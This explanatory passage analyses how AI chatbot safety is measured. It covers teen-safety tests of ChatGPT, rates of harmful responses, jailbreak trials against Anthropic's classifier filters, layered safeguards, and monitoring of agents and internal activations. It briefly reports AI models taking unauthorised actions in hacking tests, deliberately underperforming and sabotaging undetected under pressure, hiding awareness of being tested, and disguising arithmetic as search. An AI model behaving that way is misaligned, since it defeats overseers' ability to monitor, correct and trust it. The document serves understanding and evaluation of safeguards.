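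The most relevant part used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional, or general medical help. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained.

| Replies that included | Before launch | After launch |
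|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but it had missed almost as many before. It made 77% of warranted referrals before the launch and 74% after, a difference of about six replies out of 201, which chance could easily explain. The ten-point falls are harder to attribute to chance. If each reply counts as an independent result, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in hotlines runs from about 1 to 19 points. So ChatGPT offered some kind of help about as often as before, but the help became less specific and less urgent.

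The result here also depends on the definition of a crisis resource, which excludes advice to tell a trusted adult. Someone who thinks a 13-year-old with low mood should talk to a parent first would consider the same replies an improvement.

The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. No reply about eating disorders named a hotline in either round, although the share with some crisis resource rose from 78% to 83%. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted them according to the psychiatrists.

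The institute treats five severe harms as "Red Lines" and expects at least 95% of the replies that warrant a crisis resource to include one. After the launch, ChatGPT fell short on three of these harms: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. Its crisis referrals had also been below 95% before the launch. For suicide and self-harm, the rate was 88% both before and after.

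### What held and what got worse

Several protections worked. ChatGPT generally gave no instructions for self-harm or restrictive eating, and it refused every romantic or sexual role-play in the main set of tests. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote about crises to be sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

Replies became about half as long, which can help someone in distress, but they also became harder to read, with the average reading level on matched prompts rising from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. Before the launch, virtually every reply to a prompt that warranted a crisis resource included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13% did. Shorter replies leave less room for questions and hotlines, so the same change in style may explain why both declined.

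Other problems persisted. ChatGPT sometimes said it would not continue a violent role-play and then continued it. It still described its own preferences and told testers they could come back to chat whenever they liked, despite OpenAI's rule against implying that it has feelings. During one escalating conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose the better of two responses. Similar feedback probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, and people in a crisis are poor judges of which answer is safer.

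Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that the teen version of ChatGPT "isn't actually acting that differently" from the earlier one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). That fairly summarizes most of the results, and is more cautious than claiming that the launch made ChatGPT worse.

The test can't establish that the teen features caused the declines because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI did replace ChatGPT's model with GPT-5.6 Sol that August, and Sol had failed three times as often as its predecessor in OpenAI's own simulated conversations about self-harm. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two possible causes. If hotlines had become equally rare for adults, the model change would be the more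 likely explanation.

The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. This matters little for counting hotlines, since a reply either names one or doesn't, but more for judgements about quality.

### OpenAI's reply and the institute's funding

OpenAI disputes both the method and the findings. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports three objections. Much of the testing of alerts to parents took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking. OpenAI's system for estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks to reach a decision. According to OpenAI's own larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the period of the tests.

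The linking problem affects the results on alerts, but it doesn't explain missing hotlines, because teenagers get the built-in protections whether or not a parent links an account. The objection about age is stronger. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, testers using adult accounts repeatedly said they were 13, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version. The accounts might have switched later, but the test shows that a child who signs up as an adult may go at least a week without the full protections. OpenAI says it adds some weaker ones in the meantime.

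The hotline data and the institute's results could both be correct, although they appear to contradict each other. OpenAI's reply, as Fried reports it, gives no figures and doesn't distinguish the number of hotlines displayed from the share of risky conversations that included one. The number displayed would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, or if it offered hotlines to people who didn't need them.

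Even the share of replies with a hotline could rise if real conversations cover a different mix of subjects. Suppose 80% of teenagers' risky conversations concern suicide or self-harm and 20% concern substance use. At the institute's rates, the share would rise from 71% before the launch (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 4%) to 73% after it (0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 58%), even though teenagers who mentioned suicide or self-harm would see a hotline less often.

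Both OpenAI and its outside testers have a stake in the results. The web version of the Youth AI Safety Institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, discloses that the institute's funders include makers of products it evaluates, and says the institute keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it, so OpenAI's money is less of a concern than it would be if the verdict had been favourable. An advocacy group also has reasons to emphasise failures, but this one published its methods and let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors.

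That rating is not evidence of a decline. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that Common Sense Media had called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" in summer 2025. Common Sense Media rated it a high risk that October. The institute has since added tests, including longer conversations about crises, and cautions that comparing its old and new assessments doesn't directly measure how the product changed.

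### From 53% to 41%

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, reported in August 2025 that 53% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated 13-year-olds were harmful. In November 2026 it reported 41%. This drop of about a quarter is not good evidence that ChatGPT became less harmful, because the two tests are too different and too little is known about the later one.

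CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes the first test. Researchers invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. The researchers held conversations on ChatGPT accounts and received dangerous advice within minutes. They then sent all 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's API, which produced the 1,200 responses behind the 53% figure.

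The API has no teenage accounts, so the 53% describes how a model responded to difficult prompts rather than what teenagers see in ChatGPT. It is also less precise than a sample of 1,200 suggests, because the responses came from 60 prompts run 20 times each, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if all 1,200 responses were independent, and about 13 points if the 20 answers to each prompt were identical.

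In another test that October, CCDH sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The results are in CCDH's slides on the Better Internet for Kids website (2026).

| CCDH test | Model | Prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 60, repeated 20 times | 53% |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | 120 | 43% |
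| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 120 | 53% |
| November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 41%, or 82% with simple bypasses |

CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* confirms in a footnote that the August test also used GPT-4o. So GPT-4o scored 53% in one test and 43% in another two months later. Different prompts or a model update can apparently move the figure by ten points, almost as much as the 12-point fall between August 2025 and November 2026.

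With only 120 prompts per model, the ten-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o could also be due to chance. In the same test, GPT-5 offered a follow-up 99% of the time and GPT-4o 9%, a difference too large for chance to explain.

CCDH blamed the higher figure on GPT-5's use of safe completions instead of outright refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since an answer that leaves out the dangerous details and explains the rest could meet OpenAI's standard and still count as harmful under CCDH's. MLex's summary appeared on October 14, 11 days after OpenAI began rolling out an improved GPT-5, so CCDH probably did much of its testing on the older version. Its result doesn't contradict the improvement that OpenAI reported later that month.

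Little information is available about the November 2026 test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) doesn't give the number of prompts, the model, the definition of a harmful response or any reply from OpenAI. CCDH examined alerts to parents in this test, so at least some of the testing took place on teenagers' accounts in ChatGPT and not through the API. If the 41% came from those accounts, it measures a different product from the 53%.

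The rise to 82% with simple bypasses is more informative than the comparison with 2025, because CCDH presumably used the same product and definition with and without the bypasses. The rise shows how much a failure rate depends on how hard testers try. OpenAI responded to the first test by saying that conversations may begin innocently and "shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was ongoing, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

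The outside groups don't fully agree with each other either. The Youth AI Safety Institute found in September 2026 that ChatGPT generally withheld dangerous instructions from teenagers and failed mainly by not directing them to sources of help. Two months later, CCDH reported that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm. Both findings can be true if ChatGPT usually refuses, but a reader would need CCDH's prompts to know how often a teenager would get such an answer without trying to.

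### Tests of several companies at once

Most outside reports focus on ChatGPT, so it is hard to say whether competitors are safer. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published tests of four major AI platforms. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for serious attacks.

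Results like these show that safeguards can fail, but not how often they do or whether the plans would work. They are still valuable for understanding deliberate misuse. An attacker can try again after each refusal, so even a safeguard that rarely fails gives limited protection. All four platforms failed, so stronger safeguards on one might only send attackers to another.

Ranking models requires giving them all the same test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026, and described it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common ways around their refusals. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which counts for more, and the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers.

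A single score lets readers compare companies, but very different models can receive the same one. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, and so would a model that refuses 90% and answers 98%. The first is better for a service that attracts attackers, and the second for one whose users mostly ask innocent questions. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the score.

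The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves sycophancy and manipulation for later versions. It also rewards refusal, which is a poor measure of how well a chatbot responds to someone in crisis. A chatbot could earn full marks for refusing a suicidal teenager's request for instructions without ever mentioning a hotline, the failure the Youth AI Safety Institute found most often.

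Differences in access also complicate comparisons. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. That is realistic, since people who download a model can run it without any protections. But a closed model's score may reflect filters around it as well as its training, so a gap between closed and open models doesn't show whose training worked better. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, and both have a commercial interest in what counts as a risk.

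### Estimating real-world rates from WildChat

None of these tests estimates how often people encounter failures in everyday use. Outsiders can try to estimate this with WildChat, the public collection of conversations mentioned earlier. It contains about a million conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024, shared by people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. An outsider can take a random sample, have a new model write its own version of the last reply in each conversation, much as OpenAI does with private conversations in its deployment simulation, and count the failures.

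Williams and colleagues checked how accurate this is by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three OpenAI models and comparing the results with real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a dispute over one company's claim about one kind of failure.

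*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a longer analysis by two of the same researchers, added two models and covered 19 kinds of failure. Estimates based on WildChat separated common failures from rare ones well, but individual estimates could be far off. About 95% of them fell between 11 times too low and 11 times too high.

The method did much worse on six kinds of failure involving agents and tools, such as misreporting finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat's conversations predate most of these uses, so they rarely create the conditions for such failures. One encouraging exception was calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic but presents it as a search. It appeared in GPT-5.1's WildChat replies at close to its real rate, even though the old conversations contained no examples of it.

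Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps reveal dishonesty. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was larger for some failures. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the grader's errors in judging whether a model was concealing its uncertainty.

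These accuracy figures are probably close to the best an outsider could get. OpenAI's researchers used the company's own definitions and graders, and everyone else would have to write new ones. The researchers tested only OpenAI's models, on conversations people had with earlier OpenAI models. The method might be less accurate for Claude or Gemini, and only Anthropic and Google have the data to find out.

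The WildChat sample is too small, and its conversations too short, to test claims about serious harms. OpenAI measured unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, 100,000 WildChat conversations would contain about four cases, and a model with a 65% lower rate would produce one or two. Chance could explain that difference. About two-thirds of the conversations also contain only one or two user messages, so they provide little evidence about the long exchanges in which safeguards may weaken.

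WildChat is more useful for comparing companies on common failures. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for anything misaligned in the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations to test models. The rankings of those eleven models on the two tests were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

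Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### How a low rate and a high rate can both be true

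A company may report that undesired responses have fallen by almost two-thirds while an outside group reports that the same chatbot fails nearly half the time, and both can be right. The table shows how, using invented figures for a million replies from an old model and a million from a new one.

| Type of conversation | Replies | Undesired, old model | Undesired, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 999,000 | 0 | 0 |
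| Risky, typical | 950 | 190 | 57 |
| Risky, hardest | 50 | 25 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 215 | 79 |

The company can truthfully report that undesired responses fell 63%, from 215 to 79, and that only 0.008% of all replies are undesired. But testers who write prompts like those in the hardest conversations will find a 44% failure rate, only slightly below the old model's 50%.

The company's 63% figure is the better guide to how many injuries it has prevented if most of them come from typical risky conversations. If most come from the hardest ones, the reduction in harm is closer to 12%, because the number of undesired responses there fell only from 25 to 22. The company's total would hardly reflect that, since typical conversations make up 95% of the risky ones.

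Company and outside tests of similar behavior can produce fairly close results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 9.9% in OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT left out a crisis resource in 12% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that warranted one. The first figure measures breaches of OpenAI's policy and the second measures missing referrals, but they don't suggest a sharp disagreement about how safe the product is. CCDH's 41% is much higher, perhaps because its prompts were harder or its definition of harm was broader.

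Different prompts can't fully explain the disagreement between the institute's results and OpenAI's. The institute used the same prompts before and after the launch, so unless the ten-point fall in the share of responses that included hotlines was due to chance, the product's behaviour on those prompts changed. If OpenAI's data show a higher share in the same kinds of conversation, at least one of the measurements is misleading.

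The company and the testers each have half of what they need to find out:

failure rate in risky conversations = sum over all types of (share of risky conversations of that type × failure rate for that type)

Outside testers can measure the failure rate for each type, as the institute did for depression, psychosis and substance use. Only OpenAI knows how common each type is among its teenage users. It could publish those shares without revealing anyone's conversations, and the institute could then calculate whether the average teenager in trouble had become more or less likely to see a hotline.

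## Filters, monitoring and alerts around the model

A chatbot's reply depends on safeguards outside the model as well as on the model itself. A filter may have blocked an earlier answer, the product may have switched to another model, or an estimate of the user's age may have changed the rules. Companies add these safeguards to catch what training misses, but some have no effect unless a person acts.

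| Safeguard | Information it uses | What it determines | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's request | Whether the model may answer | Software |
| Output filter | The answer as the model writes it | Whether to stop it | Software |
| Rerouting | The request, the answer or both | Which model replies | Another model |
| Safety notes | Earlier conversations | Whether a past risk matters now | The model, by answering more cautiously |
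| Account monitoring | Activity across an account | Whether to restrict the account or alert someone | Often staff, after an automated flag |
| Age prediction | Clues such as topics and hours of use | Whether to treat the user as under 18 | Software |
| Parental alert | A teenager's conversations | Whether the danger is serious enough to report | The parent |
| Closing a service | The user's age | Who may use it | The company |

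### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic has published detailed results for its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. For example, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals.

The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two filters. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic did not find statistically significant, and required 23.7% more computing.

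Testers later found ways past this version. An answer in disguised language can look harmless when it is checked without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads both sides of the conversation. The new filter cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce the computation needed, they put a probe in front of it, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

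The latest version adds about 1% to computing costs. In a trial that labelled real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic treats as the false refusal rate. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would flag 50,000 of them.

Anthropic tested each version by asking people to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

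| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last row looks almost four times as good as the first, but the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attempts also aren't equivalent, since testers differ in skill and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

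No tester found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the latest version. Nor did anyone find one for the two-stage version without a probe, until experts outside the reward programme did so with automated tools and a lot of effort. A test like this shows how hard a filter is to beat for the people who tried, and a more determined group may do better.

Filters can reduce harm even when someone gets past them, because the methods used to evade them tend to make the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that two evasion methods cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49% and 32%. The loss in capability varies widely, though, and a better method might cause a much smaller one.

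A high block rate is easier to achieve against a single known attack. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new filter, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocked that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the known problem, but it doesn't show how the filter would handle an unreported method.

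### What remains after two layers

When a filter checks a model's answers, the share of risky requests that still end badly is:

remaining failure rate = model's failure rate × share of those failures that the filter misses

If a model fails on 2% of risky requests and the filter catches 90% of those failures, failures get through on 0.2% of risky requests. This calculation holds only if the 90% applies to this model's own failures. A company might instead have measured it on a general collection of bad answers, many of them obvious ones that a well-trained model would never give. The failures left after training are often subtler, and a filter may miss them for the same reasons the model did. If it catches only 60% of them, failures get through on 0.8% of risky requests, four times as many.

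The difference between a 0.2% and a 0.8% success rate matters most when someone keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a person who made 100 of them would have an 18% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 55% chance at the higher. Blocking an account after repeated attempts can therefore prevent failures that a slightly better filter would not.

Anthropic's first result suits this calculation because the 86% of attacks that succeeded without filters had already got past Claude's own training, and the filters stopped about 95% of them. Developers can also look for layers that fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger classifier each detected signs the other missed, so the two together did better than either alone.

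OpenAI's workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, show the effect of overlapping layers. The table breaks down the bad outcomes by type, with and without the confirmation policy.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
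| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Astra's rate of bad outcomes by only 12%, from 3.4% to 3.0%. A 57% cut, like the one it produced for Sol, would have lowered the rate to about 1.4%. A company that multiplied the two improvements together would have predicted half as many failures as it got.

This is probably because training and the policy prevent many of the same mistakes. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy, so the model may pause before a purchase even without the policy's instructions. Unlike a filter, the policy works only if the model obeys it. Most of its remaining benefit for Astra is in transactions, where it is fairly clear when to ask first. It had no measurable effect on data leaks, perhaps because the model doesn't stop to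 ask when it fails to recognize that it is sharing something private.

As in the router example, the reduction credited to the model or the policy depends on which is counted first. Replacing Sol with Astra cut bad outcomes by 15.4 percentage points without the policy, but by only 5.0 with it.

Companies sometimes discover that they had fewer layers of protection than they thought. After Claude took unauthorised actions during hacking tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. When that set-up was wrong, little else prevented the model from reaching real systems.

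### Sending a request to another model

A filter can send a request to a different model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests in areas such as cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The user still got an answer, but from a model that would be less help with an attack. OpenAI's router, described earlier, sends messages from people in distress to a model that handles distress better.

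A mistaken switch inconveniences the user less than a refusal, so a company can accept more mistaken switches than mistaken refusals. Anthropic set Fable's safeguards to catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That is up to 100 times the 0.05% reported for the latest Constitutional Classifiers, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards covered more subjects.

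In biology, Anthropic went further and at first blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter. The early filter had a wide safety margin, so it also caught questions that were almost certainly innocent, such as how to read a lab result. In August, after rewriting the rules and retraining the filter, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer switches in biology.

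That figure measures convenience. To judge whether safety suffered, a reader would also need the share of dangerous requests that the filter caught before and after the change. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful requests and on professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons, but it gave no rate. If almost everything the old filter caught was harmless, an 85% cut could leave the protection intact, but it could also let through a few dangerous requests that the old filter's wide margin caught by accident.

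Some legitimate researchers need answers that the filter blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic therefore judges the customer rather than each request, and the customer may be easier to check. However, a stolen or misused Mythos account gives access to far more than a Fable account would.

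### Notes carried between conversations

Filters that check one exchange at a time can miss a danger that builds up slowly. Someone might describe a violent grudge on Monday, then ask a question on Thursday that is alarming only in light of Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to pick up warning signs across a long conversation. It also describes the addition of safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes when it detects a serious risk.

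The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. When ChatGPT can see a note, it may try to calm the situation, leave out details or suggest something safer.

| Test | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
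| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind these percentages, which makes them hard to interpret. If they are relative increases, a 50% improvement means ChatGPT had previously given the safe response in at most two-thirds of the tests. It could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe responses by three-quarters, or from 40% to 60%, which would cut them by only a third.

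The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and they don't isolate the effect of the notes. The gains within one conversation came from new policies and training, while the gains across conversations came from both the notes and training in how to use them. OpenAI could measure the effect of the notes alone by running the same model with and without them, as it did with the confirmation policy.

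In more than 4,000 checks, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the notes had a small error and scored 4, or that one in six was completely wrong and scored 1. This difference matters because a seriously mistaken note could affect many answers. If a note records a novelist's fictional murder plot as a real one, for example, the novelist might get guarded answers for as long as the note lasts, without knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes, but few people in a test of everyday chats would have a mistaken note.

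### Monitoring accounts and agents

Automated monitoring can also refer cases to people, such as the staff who review possible crises for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. People can notice a joke or a quotation that a classifier misreads, but they can't review every case. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the estimated 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in October 2025, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers, before counting false alarms. Monitoring on this scale has to select the cases that seem most serious, and it may select the wrong ones.

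Detecting a risk protects users only if it leads to action. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged his messages. If so, the problem in his case was what happened after the flags, and a more accurate classifier would not have fixed it.

Monitoring agents raises a different problem, since an agent can do damage within seconds. OpenAI monitors every task in which Astra uses tools, inside the company and in its products. The internal system pages staff who can stop the task. This monitoring depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which reveals less in Astra than in earlier models. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do poor work in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. These results don't show that Astra hides misbehaviour on its own, but they make a lack of alerts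 weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

### Monitors that read internal activity

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor can use the model's internal activity instead. The probe in Anthropic's filters uses this activity only to detect whether an exchange is harmful. A newer method translates the activity into sentences that people can read.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one moment and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals,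 so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing. When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't write that it had.

Training rewards accurate numbers, though, and doesn't directly require the sentences to be true. A description could read well and still mislead, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A monitor that has to react during a conversation has much less time for such checks.

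*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and that tools for doing this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to the update, the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read.

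In the layer calculation, such a monitor would be most valuable if it caught failures that can't be detected from the text. Catching even a modest share of those could prevent more harm than further improving a text filter. Estimating the benefit requires knowing how often the monitors miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI's protections for teenagers work only on accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers, and people can enter a false date of birth. OpenAI therefore uses a model to estimate age. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the estimate is based on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they give. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches an eligible account to the teen version, and an adult can ask to switch back by verifying their age.

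OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes the main setting that changes, which makes ChatGPT more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence, romantic role-play and extreme dieting. Teenagers can't turn it off, but a parent with a linked account may be able to. Changes may not take effect immediately, and ChatGPT sometimes keeps its earlier behaviour in existing conversations, so a teenager in the middle of a long, troubling exchange could be among the last to benefit.

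Age prediction can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child. It missed the institute's testers who said they were 13 on adult accounts, as described earlier. Some delay is unavoidable because the system relies on patterns of use, and a new account has hardly any. A faster system would have to act on weaker evidence and would put more adults in the teen version. OpenAI has not published rates for either error alongside the setting's description, so parents can't tell how likely the system is to catch a child who lied about their age.

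### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can notify a parent when a linked teenager appears to be in serious danger. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in October that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours later. A parent who learns of a crisis a day late may still be able to arrange care, but can't help with immediate danger.

The institute's next round of tests, in 2026, had worse results. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI had already announced additional notifications about eating disorders. Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

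The sample is small, but if 13 similar accounts produced no alerts, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert is about 21%. The result doesn't establish why the alerts were missing. The new accounts had little history and, if OpenAI's objection about linking is right, many were also not yet fully linked. Either explanation is a problem for parents who believe that alerts are working when they aren't. Testers could separate the two explanations by waiting until OpenAI confirmed the link and then sending the same messages from new and old accounts.

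Even a reliable alert reaches only some families. Common Sense Media points out that parents have to know about the controls, link the accounts and get their teenager's agreement. If a fifth of teenagers had a linked account, half of the real crises on those accounts triggered an alert and half of those alerts arrived in time, parents would hear about roughly 5% of all crises in time. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of linked accounts would help as much as perfect detection.

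### Closing a service to minors

In late 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a safeguard that doesn't require judging individual conversations. How much this reduces harm depends on how well the company can identify users under 18 and on what the excluded teenagers do instead.

Suppose a service has 100,000 teenage users, contributes to ten injuries a year among them, and then bans them all. Sixty thousand stop using chatbots, 30,000 move to a rival that is twice as dangerous, and 10,000 stay by posing as adults, which doubles their risk because they lose the protections for teenagers. The rival would then contribute to six injuries a year and the original service to two. The company would measure an 80% fall in injuries on its own service, but the total among these teenagers would fall by only a fifth, from ten to eight.

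The true figures could be much better, especially if companion chatbots are hard to replace or if most teenagers lose interest. They could also be worse for those who had come to depend on a chatbot, as the families' lawyers feared. A ban is easiest to justify when a company has good evidence of serious harm and no safeguard that works within conversations.

### False alarms and privacy

A safeguard can be wrong about most of the people it flags and still be worth having, depending on what it does to them. Let p be the chance that a flag is correct, B the harm that acting prevents when it is correct, and C the harm that acting does when it is mistaken. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

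p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier example, in which 9% of flagged messages were truly risky, B would have to be about ten times C. Adding a helpline number to a reply does so little harm that it easily passes this test. Banning an account or telling a parent can do much more. A false alert to a parent can make a teenager stop confiding in anyone, and in an abusive home it could put them in danger. It makes sense to use low thresholds for mild responses and to require stronger evidence or human review before drastic ones.

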